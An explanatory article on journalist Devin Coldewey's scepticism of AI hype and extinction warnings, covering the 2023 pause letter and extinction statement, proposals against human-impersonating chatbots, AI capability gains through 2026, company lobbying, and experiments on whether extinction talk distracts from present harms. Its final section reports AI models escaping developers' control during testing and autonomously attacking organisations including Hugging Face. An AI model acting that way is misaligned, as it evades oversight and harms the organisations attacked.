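# Devin Coldewey on AI hype and warnings of human extinction

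## What has Devin Coldewey said about AI hype and extinction warnings?

Devin Coldewey is a Seattle-based writer who covered technology and science for TechCrunch, an American online newspaper about technology and start-ups. In 2023 he was among the journalists who criticized both the promises that companies and their admirers made for artificial intelligence and the warnings that it could drive humanity extinct. He argued, roughly, that people were overselling the software and that the warnings were overblown and rather convenient for some of those who issued them. It isn't immediately clear how much of this is his own view and how much comes from people he reported on or from the producers who wrote up his podcast appearances.

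On his personal website, Coldewey describes himself as a writer and photographer. He lists technology, science and space as his subjects at TechCrunch, and says he has also written for MSNBC.com, NBC News and the camera site DPReview and appeared on radio and television. He writes that he is "currently" at TechCrunch, but the stories listed under the biography match the news of May 2024, so the page doesn't establish where he works now.

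Coldewey wrote as a reporter for general readers, and most of the sceptical case about extinction is made in the popular media. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper that collects and evaluates such arguments, notes that hardly any scholarly publications develop the position rigorously, though it names a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. Anyone weighing the case therefore has to rely on columns, interviews and podcasts, where people speak loosely. Coldewey's views are harder still to assess because the evidence for what he said is second-hand: podcast listings, a directory entry and his own list of headlines, not the text of his articles or a transcript of the episodes.

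### What he was responding to

OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The launch set off what the public broadcaster KQED called an "AI hype machine", a frenzy of promotion and investment that pushed some technology companies' valuations to record heights.

"AI hype" here means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Jascha Bareis of the University of Fribourg has tried to work out where such claims come from. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, went through company websites, blog entries and interviews by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and articles in the *New York Times*, and concluded that privileged "hypers" and a media frenzy drove the excitement about chatbots between them. If that is right, a technology reporter who complains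 about hype is complaining about something his own trade helps to make. (Bareis did not study TechCrunch, but it's hard to see why a newspaper about start-ups would be exempt.)

Many critics in 2023 thought warnings of AI doom were close to hype, because a person who calls a program dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, made this complaint about the first of the two public warnings discussed here. Fortune (2023) reported her view that its signatories were feeding AI hype even as they claimed to be pointing out AI's dangers.

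That warning was the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It was dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing them. The letter also asked governments for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and watermarking to help people tell real material from synthetic, among other measures.

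The Future of Life Institute's open letter was narrower than its reputation. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research, or to the use of products already on the market. The fears behind it were broad, though. The signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Only the first two could happen with fairly ordinary software.

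More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it made the news on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The count later passed 31,000, but no pause followed.

The second warning, the one-sentence extinction statement, came on 30 May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center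 for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

In this debate, researchers use "existential risk" to mean the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics use "AI doomerism" for the view that such a catastrophe is likely. That label fits the extinction statement only loosely, because the statement includes no probability or date. A person can think extinction unlikely, at a few per cent say, and still want governments to treat it as a priority, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

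The statement also doesn't request any particular action. The signatories of the pause letter were asking the leading laboratories to stop something they were doing. Altman had complained that the letter missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and some weeks later he signed the statement, which would not have required OpenAI to change its plans. This is a fair part of why some journalists were suspicious of it, but its brevity had another purpose, since more people will sign a short sentence than a long list of demands. On the page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it widely known how many experts took those risks seriously.

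### What he wrote and said in 2023 and 2024

Coldewey's first relevant piece is a news report on other people's opinions. On 31 March 2023, Bender and three other researchers who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models published a reply to the pause letter, whose organisers had cited the paper in support. Coldewey covered the reply for TechCrunch the same day. A directory of articles lists his report, dated 1 April, as *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter they say 'ignores the actual harms'* (2023). The words "they say" and the inner quotation marks attribute the criticism to the ethicists. Coldewey's decision to cover the reply may suggest some sympathy, but reporters often cover people they disagree with.

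Coldewey, a senior reporter at TechCrunch, gave his own views in "The Great Pretender", a TechCrunch article from around the start of April, and in that month's *TechCrunch Podcast* episode "The AI machines are coming for thought work", where the host, Darrell Etherington, interviewed him. A reposted copy of the show notes from TechCrunch (2023) links to three articles, with "The Great Pretender" first. According to the producers' description at TechCrunch, Coldewey talked about how AI hype was overshadowing some of the technology's "shadier possible cultural side effects".

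That sentence is useful because it outlines an argument that there are cultural side effects and that excitement keeps people from noticing them, but the producers wrote it. The same few lines also describe the machines "evolving" until they become "the content creators themselves", which is inflated language that a critic of hype would object to. It would be odd to attribute that language to Coldewey, and we have to be just as cautious about attributing the parts of the description that sound more like him.

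The caution matters most for the episode of 2 June 2023, three days after the extinction statement. TechCrunch's *AI doomerism is overblown and other TC news* (2023) has the bluntest title and ties Coldewey most directly to the subject. The producers wrote that the loudest calls for regulation had them wondering how much of the fear was warranted and how much was "self-serving theater". They then announced that Coldewey would join Etherington to discuss why doomerism was overblown and why the "blowhards" behind it wanted it that way. Producers write such blurbs to attract listeners, and neither quoted phrase is Coldewey's, at least on this evidence.

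The episode is also only 20 minutes long, and the producers linked it to seven articles, on topics as varied as a new Meta headset, an Android app that spied on its users and the imprisonment of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. The first article is TechCrunch's news story on the extinction statement, written by another reporter, Natasha Lomas. The statement also gave the episode its title, so it probably took up a good share of the time, but Coldewey would still have had only minutes to make his case.

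Calling a fear "overblown" can mean that the feared outcome is impossible, that it is possible but much less likely than people say, or only that other dangers should come first. Later events bear on these positions differently, and the description doesn't show which one Coldewey took.

He returned to the subject under his own name on 21 December 2023 with "Against pseudanthropy", an opinion piece titled with his word for software impersonating humans. The piece is the clearest sign that, by the end of that year, his worry was a danger that fluent software can pose without being superhuman.

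Despite his criticisms, Coldewey seems to have been willing to be impressed by AI when there was a concrete result to look at. The stories listed on his website around May 2024 include one about a large update to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and a free web tool for researchers. Its headline, which calls the update "huge", is plainly favourable. Other stories covered OpenAI offering a look at the instructions behind its models and the problem of paying creators whose work goes into generative AI. He judged the Rabbit r1, a handheld AI gadget, to have "shipped half-baked", and added that this was "kind of the point". Editors often write or rewrite headlines, so they are imperfect evidence of his opinions.

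### The claims to test

The claim most safely attributed to Coldewey is that people oversell AI's abilities. Hype was the announced topic of his April interview, and he published two articles on or around the theme that year. The description of the April episode is about what hype hides, and it doesn't specify which abilities he thought fell short or whether he expected them to keep falling short. Saying in 2023 that chatbots were worse than advertised is very different from predicting that they would never get much better.

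The claim that extinction warnings serve the companies issuing them is harder to attribute to Coldewey, because it rests on the producers' wording for the June episode. Producers would be unlikely to announce that a guest will explain something he then denies, so Coldewey very likely defended some version of the claim. But there are weaker and stronger versions. Executives might simply benefit from talk that makes their products sound powerful, or they might deliberately exaggerate the danger to get that benefit. They might also be seeking regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them, in this case to burden smaller rivals. The phrase about wanting it that way points to a motive, which is much harder to prove than a lucky side effect.

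The claim that present harms such as deception, bias, fraud and the exploitation of workers get neglected is only partly Coldewey's. If the April description is accurate, he said that hype was drawing attention away from AI's bad effects. The ethicists he had reported on a few days earlier blamed the pause letter, with its talk of powerful digital minds. Someone who believes, as Bender does, that the warnings are themselves a form of hype can treat these as a single claim, and Coldewey may well have done so. But on the evidence of 2023, the ethicists were the first to argue that fear of extinction in particular draws attention away from present harms, and Coldewey is linked to that argument mostly by association.

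## Were AI's abilities oversold, and is imitation of humans the nearer danger?

Coldewey wanted to ban software from impersonating people, which he called "pseudanthropy". This account of his proposal relies on a passage from his article *Against pseudanthropy* quoted in an admiring blog post of the same name, not on the full article. He said AI systems must identify themselves, with unmistakable signals, as "the sophisticated statistical models they are". He wanted anyone to be able to recognise AI output immediately, without an expert or a forensic audit. Otherwise, he warned, billions of people would deal with machines without knowing or agreeing to it, when they might have acted differently if they had known.

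The blogger also reports one specific rule, that AI systems should speak only in rhyming couplets, like Snow White's magic mirror, and calls it a bit silly. It probably is, but it meets Coldewey's standard better than a label would. Anyone can crop a label out of a picture, or leave it behind when pasting text into an email, but the rhyme stays in the words. (Today, admittedly, a second program could turn the verse back into prose in seconds.)

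### Mind, ability and deception

Critics of chatbots tend to treat three complaints as one: that the programs have no minds, that they can't do much, and that they mislead people about what they are. In this passage, Coldewey makes the complaints about minds and deception but not the one about ability. The word "sophisticated", if anything, suggests that the programs are capable.

The best-known sceptical view of machine minds comes from Bender and her co-authors, who called large language models "stochastic parrots". *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the American consumer-rights group Public Citizen, takes up their view that the programs produce natural-sounding text by statistical means and understand none of it. Robert Wright argues the opposite in a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026). He points out that nobody gives a language model a dictionary, yet in learning to predict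 the next word it develops a subtle system for representing what words mean. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, describes sceptics' answer to at least some of the evidence for machine minds. They suspect that models only seem to grasp what other people are thinking because researchers examine them with tests designed for humans.

People can judge what the software can do without settling this argument. "Statistical" describes how a program works and doesn't obviously limit what it can achieve. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player, though hardly anyone thinks they have minds.

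Deception doesn't depend on ability either. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built Eliza, a simple chatbot that could do almost nothing useful, and was disturbed by how quickly people formed a relationship with it. He wrote that very short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". A program may lack a mind and mislead its users however capable it is, so a critic who was right about both in 2023 could still have been badly wrong about AI's abilities.

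### The record on ability

In 2023 it was reasonable to complain that AI's abilities were oversold. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic at the time. Two years later they came close to the world's best school-age competitors in mathematics, and by the summer of 2026 they were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

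Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers from the research group Epoch AI, give an idea of how fast AI has improved. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, joined a forecasting panel and estimated that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the actual scores were 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

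Experts' forecasts were no better for problems without known answers. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI would first solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted this sort of progress. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

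In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in work of this difficulty. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it failed at most of them, but each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model's success did not come mainly from finding single cases that disprove a conjecture.

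One can also ask whether anyone cared about these problems. By Leech and colleagues' count, the release covered 90 of the open problems that AI systems rank as the top 500 in mathematics, and at least three of the results were at the level of a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize. Over a few months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that this left most mathematicians shocked and disoriented. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

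The pattern is similar in software engineering, though the figures are noisier. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. In January 2026 the best model METR had measured could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, could complete about half of those that take about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March thought this forecast was much too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warns against taking the 12 hours literally, since the plausible range ran from about five hours to 66.

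The gains for businesses have been much smaller. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Yet 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive. Respondents had also overestimated AI's effect on staffing, as the share who predicted in 2025 that it would shrink their workforce was about double the share who now report that it did. Todd, though enthusiastic about AI, agrees that large effects on employment and GDP have not appeared.

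The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's mathematical results. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thinks it a mistake to dwell on this, because he expects that people who understood the new ideas would find uses for some of them. Mathematics may also make AI look slightly more capable than it is, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a company has no comparable way to check whether a chatbot has improved its business.

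Some of the promises made about AI in 2023 surely went beyond what anyone could have shown at the time, but a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true. On Todd's scoring, the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. He looked at forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026, so his finding doesn't show that the advertising of 2023 was accurate. He also isn't a neutral judge, because readers had accused him of believing the hype. The record in mathematics doesn't depend on his judgement. Anyone who used "oversold" to mean that the software would stay feeble was wrong, though it's not clear that Coldewey ever meant that.

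### Is imitation the nearer danger?

The best reason to think imitation of humans is the nearer danger is that human-like chatbots had already done harm by 2023, when they were far weaker. Public Citizen collected cases from news reports. A young man in Britain told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". A Belgian father of two took his own life after talking with another chatbot for several weeks. Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, after he announced that its language model was sentient.

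As far as one can tell, these men all knew they were talking to software, and Lemoine's job was to work on it. Coldewey's warning about consent doesn't describe them, because it concerns people who deal with a machine "unknowingly." Public Citizen distinguishes people who mistake a program for a person from people who know it is a program but come to believe it has a mind. A notice helps the first group but may do little for the second. Coldewey wants more than a notice, though, since he also wants to stop programs from behaving like living, thinking peers.

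A nearer danger isn't necessarily a greater one. It is also harder to tell which dangers are nearer as AI becomes more capable, because the same progress improves its imitation of humans and brings closer any dangers that require a very capable machine. In 2023 it was fairly safe to assume that fluent chatbots were a current problem and that superhuman ones would come later. That assumption is much less safe at the end of 2026.

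### Counterfeit people and a ban on "I"

Others besides Coldewey wanted a line between people and programs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called human-like AI systems "counterfeit people", a phrase that Public Citizen credits to him and adopts. The comparison with money is useful because a forged banknote is a problem even if it fools only some shopkeepers. People who know that forgeries are circulating begin to doubt real banknotes too.

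Seven months before Coldewey's proposal, Kevin Munger made a narrower one in *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns* (2023). He wanted to stop language models from calling themselves "I" or using "we" for themselves and humans together. He argued that ChatGPT caused a frenzy, when an earlier model had not, because its conversational form led users to feel that they were talking to another person. He wanted the output of language models to be as plainly non-human as a page of Google results. In his view, users who sense a person behind the text are "emotionally defrauded" because they overestimate how much human intention went into it.

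A ban on "I" is easier to picture than a ban on pseudanthropy, because a regulator can look for a pronoun, but it also covers less. A cloned voice on the telephone could fool a listener without using the word. Coldewey's rule would cover the voice, but someone would have to decide what counts as impersonation. Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024) explain in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* that this is difficult because language is itself human, which makes it hard to specify a less human way of using it, and because people disagree about what seems human. They would probably let a program say "you're welcome" but not claim to have a child, as one program did.

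Enforcement is the obvious worry. Munger conceded that his rule might not be technically feasible, but he thought legislators should pass it anyway and let Sam Altman choose between working out how to comply, leaving the American market and going to jail. One of his readers, Jacques Distler, replied that compliance would be trivial. That seems right for a large company, but the rule would do little to stop determined fraudsters. Meta had made its LLaMA model freely available to developers, and after it leaked to the message board 4chan, people used it to build a chatbot that could produce ethnic slurs. They are unlikely to have followed a rule about pronouns. A defender of the rule could reply that most people use this software through a few large services, so binding those services would still change what people consider normal.

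Distler objected that he couldn't see the point. He thought there were better ways to mark text as machine-made, including the watermark that OpenAI had developed, and better ways to make ChatGPT unpleasant to use, if that was the aim. But a watermark that only a program can detect doesn't meet Coldewey's requirement that anyone should recognise AI output immediately. And plainer wording need not be unpleasant. The blog FlowingData quotes a *New York Times* report in which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rewrites a ChatGPT refusal, originally phrased as a personal apology, to say that OpenAI designed the model not to answer such requests. His version is no harder to read, and it tells the user who is responsible.

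A strict ban would also rule out some useful systems, however. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) catalogues systems built to imitate humans, including practice partners for learning a skill, companions, stand-ins that spare someone drudgery, and simulated voices that tell the stories of dead or missing children. It also lists harms, among them over-reliance, emotional dependence and manipulation. Some of the benefits depend on the resemblance, since it's hard to rehearse a difficult conversation with a system that doesn't talk like a person. A ban that exempted users who knowingly choose an imitation would keep most of these uses, but it would also allow companion apps, where dependence is a particular worry.

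### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far preferred to require disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and its transparency duties fall on both the companies that provide AI systems and those that deploy them (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). The duties cover chatbots, image generators, synthetic audio and video, emotion-recognition systems and tools that can make deepfakes (John, 2026, *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*). Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has put the penalties for "high-risk" uses of AI on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*), so the rules closest to Coldewey's concern took effect before some that might sound more urgent. California also has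 a disclosure law, SB 243, for companion chatbots.

A duty to disclose is much weaker than a ban on pseudanthropy. A company could still sell a chatbot with a name, a warm voice and a sense of humour, provided that users can find out what it is. Cheng and colleagues doubt that disclosure is always enough, and warn that careless measures can even make a system seem more human. In their example, a chatbot told a user that happiness was different for an AI like itself than for a human. The chatbot disclosed that it was an AI, but also suggested that it had a self and some familiarity with happiness.

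## Do extinction warnings serve AI companies and hide present harms?

Coldewey aimed his proposal at software that people were already using. Many critics of the extinction warnings complained that the warnings suited AI companies, and that talk of a distant catastrophe drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. People often make these complaints together, but either could be true without the other. A warning from a professor with nothing to gain, for example, could still distract people from present harms.

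The complaint about profit, or the self-interest argument, is roughly that extinction warnings benefit AI companies and we should therefore discount them. When the head of a company warns that its software may one day wipe out humanity, customers and investors conclude that the software must be extraordinarily powerful. Politicians who believe the warning want rules, and they turn for help to the people who seem to understand the danger, which makes regulatory capture possible. The warnings also draw attention to a machine that might exist in ten years, so fewer people ask about the one on sale today.

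Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that Anthropic has concentrated since its first safety policy on catastrophes that may come later and has paid too little attention to current problems such as ordinary chatbot errors. Meanwhile, people have used its chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and to steal data from the Mexican government.

Suppose Khlaaf is right, and the rest of the argument too. It would still show only that the warnings are useful to the companies. Executives might believe them anyway, and they might be true whether or not executives believe them. A firm that sells burglar alarms profits when people fear burglars, but that doesn't make burglary rare. (The comparison is kind to AI companies, since the alarm firm isn't also training the burglars.)

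A motive does affect how much weight someone's word deserves. If an executive would have signed the extinction statement whether or not he believed it, his signature is hardly evidence that the risk is real. Other signatories did not run an AI company, including Bengio and Hinton, whom Goudarzi lists as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. They may enjoy hearing that their field will decide the fate of the world, but the commercial motive explains their signatures much less well than it explains Altman's.

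The self-interest argument is also a little too easy to make. Almost any proposal about AI benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary doesn't tell us much. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post on the pause letter, points out that a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while other companies caught up, including many where the letter's signatories worked. Margaret Mitchell, one of the ethicists who replied to the letter, told Reuters that its narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, and Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor. Critics saw self-interest in the pause letter because it would hurt the leading company, and in the extinction statement because it would help the leading companies. Both suspicions may be correct, as the signatories were partly different people.

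Personal sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a statement. In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown at about the same time. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged. Coxon gave up a job, which suggests that at least some people inside the companies have meant what they said. The executives had not yet given up anything, and a slowdown that applied to everyone might protect their lead.

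### What the companies wanted from lawmakers

If companies warn of catastrophe to get convenient rules, their dealings with lawmakers should show it. An early test is California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required safety testing for many advanced models that cost more than $100 million to develop, and required developers to explain how they could turn a model off if it went wrong, which Cyprus Mail (2024) called a kill switch. Anthropic helped shape revisions to the bill, then cautiously supported it. Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The governor vetoed the bill.

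If AI companies were acting out of self-interest, we would expect them to influence a bill and then endorse it. But the $100 million threshold counts against the version of this argument in which big companies want regulation to crush small ones, since a small start-up would rarely spend that much on a model. The same is true of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which required the biggest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. KQED reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back it. So more than two years after Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, neither of their companies had endorsed this fairly modest bill. That fits badly with the idea that they wanted regulation to shut out rivals, and rather better with the idea that they were happier to warn of extinction than to be regulated.

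The clearest evidence of a company trying to shape the rules came in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would make it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to show a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, but the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

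Safety advocates were angry, partly because a stronger bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, was already before Congress. Hashim (2026) compares the two in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of failing to block it. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, a law Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, though the FRONTIER Act would do the same. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft was the better of the two on company security and on models that escape containment.

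Anthropic's lobbying doesn't match the accusation of 2023 very well, though. Critics then suspected companies of exaggerating the danger to get regulation that suited them, but in 2026 they accused Anthropic of asking for too little protection against a danger it had described itself. Hashim attributes this to the executive branch having targeted the company, which was now mainly concerned with protecting itself. Any large company might lobby for that reason, including one that had never mentioned extinction. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, offered a milder account, quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wanted in law. He also promised to revise the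 wording on state laws.

Three years after publishing the extinction statement, which Amodei signed, the Center for AI Safety released a statement against his company, Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers also say that Anthropic warns about AI systems that build better AI systems while pitching the same prospect to investors as a core advantage. If so, Anthropic was using the same claim as a warning and an advertisement, as one would expect if the self-interest argument is right.

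The warnings didn't frighten investors away. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. It's hard to tell whether the warnings helped, because investors had plenty of other reasons to buy.

The statement's signatories illustrate why motive and truth are separate questions. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The two can agree that Anthropic profits from its warnings and still disagree about whether the warnings are true.

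### The distraction argument

In 2023, Coldewey reported on a reply by the ethicists Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a summary published with the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they write that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations deploying automated systems. They want regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

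According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, and had proposed some of them in 2021. But they objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas and steered the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds".

This reply makes one claim about attention and another about responsibility. The first, which researchers can test, is that people who worry about future machines worry less about present harms. The second is that talk of powerful minds makes the machine sound responsible for harm, when people built it and chose to use it. The second claim could be fair even if the first is false.

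Talk of human extinction from AI had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk. The essay also quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". But politicians can hear such warnings without neglecting present harms, and at least some British legislators were alert to the risk of distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

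The best test of the claim about attention is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the headlines consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

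If extinction talk distracts from immediate harms, people who read the extinction headlines should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The differences were as follows.

| Study | Participants | Capability (1–5 scale) | Likelihood (1–10 scale) | Impact (1–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | not measured | not measured |
| May 2024 | 3,000, half in the US and half in the UK | not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
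| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument predicts. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some apparent effects were bound to appear by chance, and after adjustment only the rise of 0.18 in the February study was clearly significant. The extinction headlines did raise participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

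The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the May study, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). The larger June study didn't reproduce it, which is fairly reassuring. But all the June participants were American and half of the May participants were British, so an effect in Britain remains possible. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quoted Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones, a cautious wording that is more accurate than the paper's title.

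The method also makes distraction hard to detect. Participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers see them for months. The researchers also asked about bias, misinformation and lost jobs by name, and a person who has stopped thinking about a problem may still call it serious when asked about it.

More importantly, the experiments' participants were members of the public, whereas the ethicists were worried about what regulators do. A person can worry about two things at once, but grant money and front-page space are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots as human, takes the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, as applied to individuals. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulatory attention and the setting of political agendas. It also cites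 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

In the EU's AI Act, legislators addressed both present harms and the risks of advanced AI. The law's disclosure duties took effect on the same day that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce rules on risk against developers of advanced models. One law can't settle whether extinction warnings hide present harms, and nobody knows what legislators would have done without the extinction statement.

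Warnings of extinction may not even distract people very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings had not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages were about everyday matters such as jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, so they had good reason to hope that extinction warnings worked. Public interest surged after Coxon's resignation ten months later, which suggests that the indifference may not have been permanent.

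### Present and future harms in 2026

In 2023 critics could treat machines escaping human control as a story about the future. Mitchell, who then worked at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, told Reuters that year that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

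The hacking of four organisations is very far from human extinction, and it doesn't prove that the signatories of the extinction statement were right. A model that can leave a test and break into a company's systems would still need many other abilities, and probably much human negligence, before it threatened everyone. But the incidents harmed identifiable victims and were small examples of what the signatories had warned about, so people who now ask regulators to look at loss of control are asking them to look at a present problem too.

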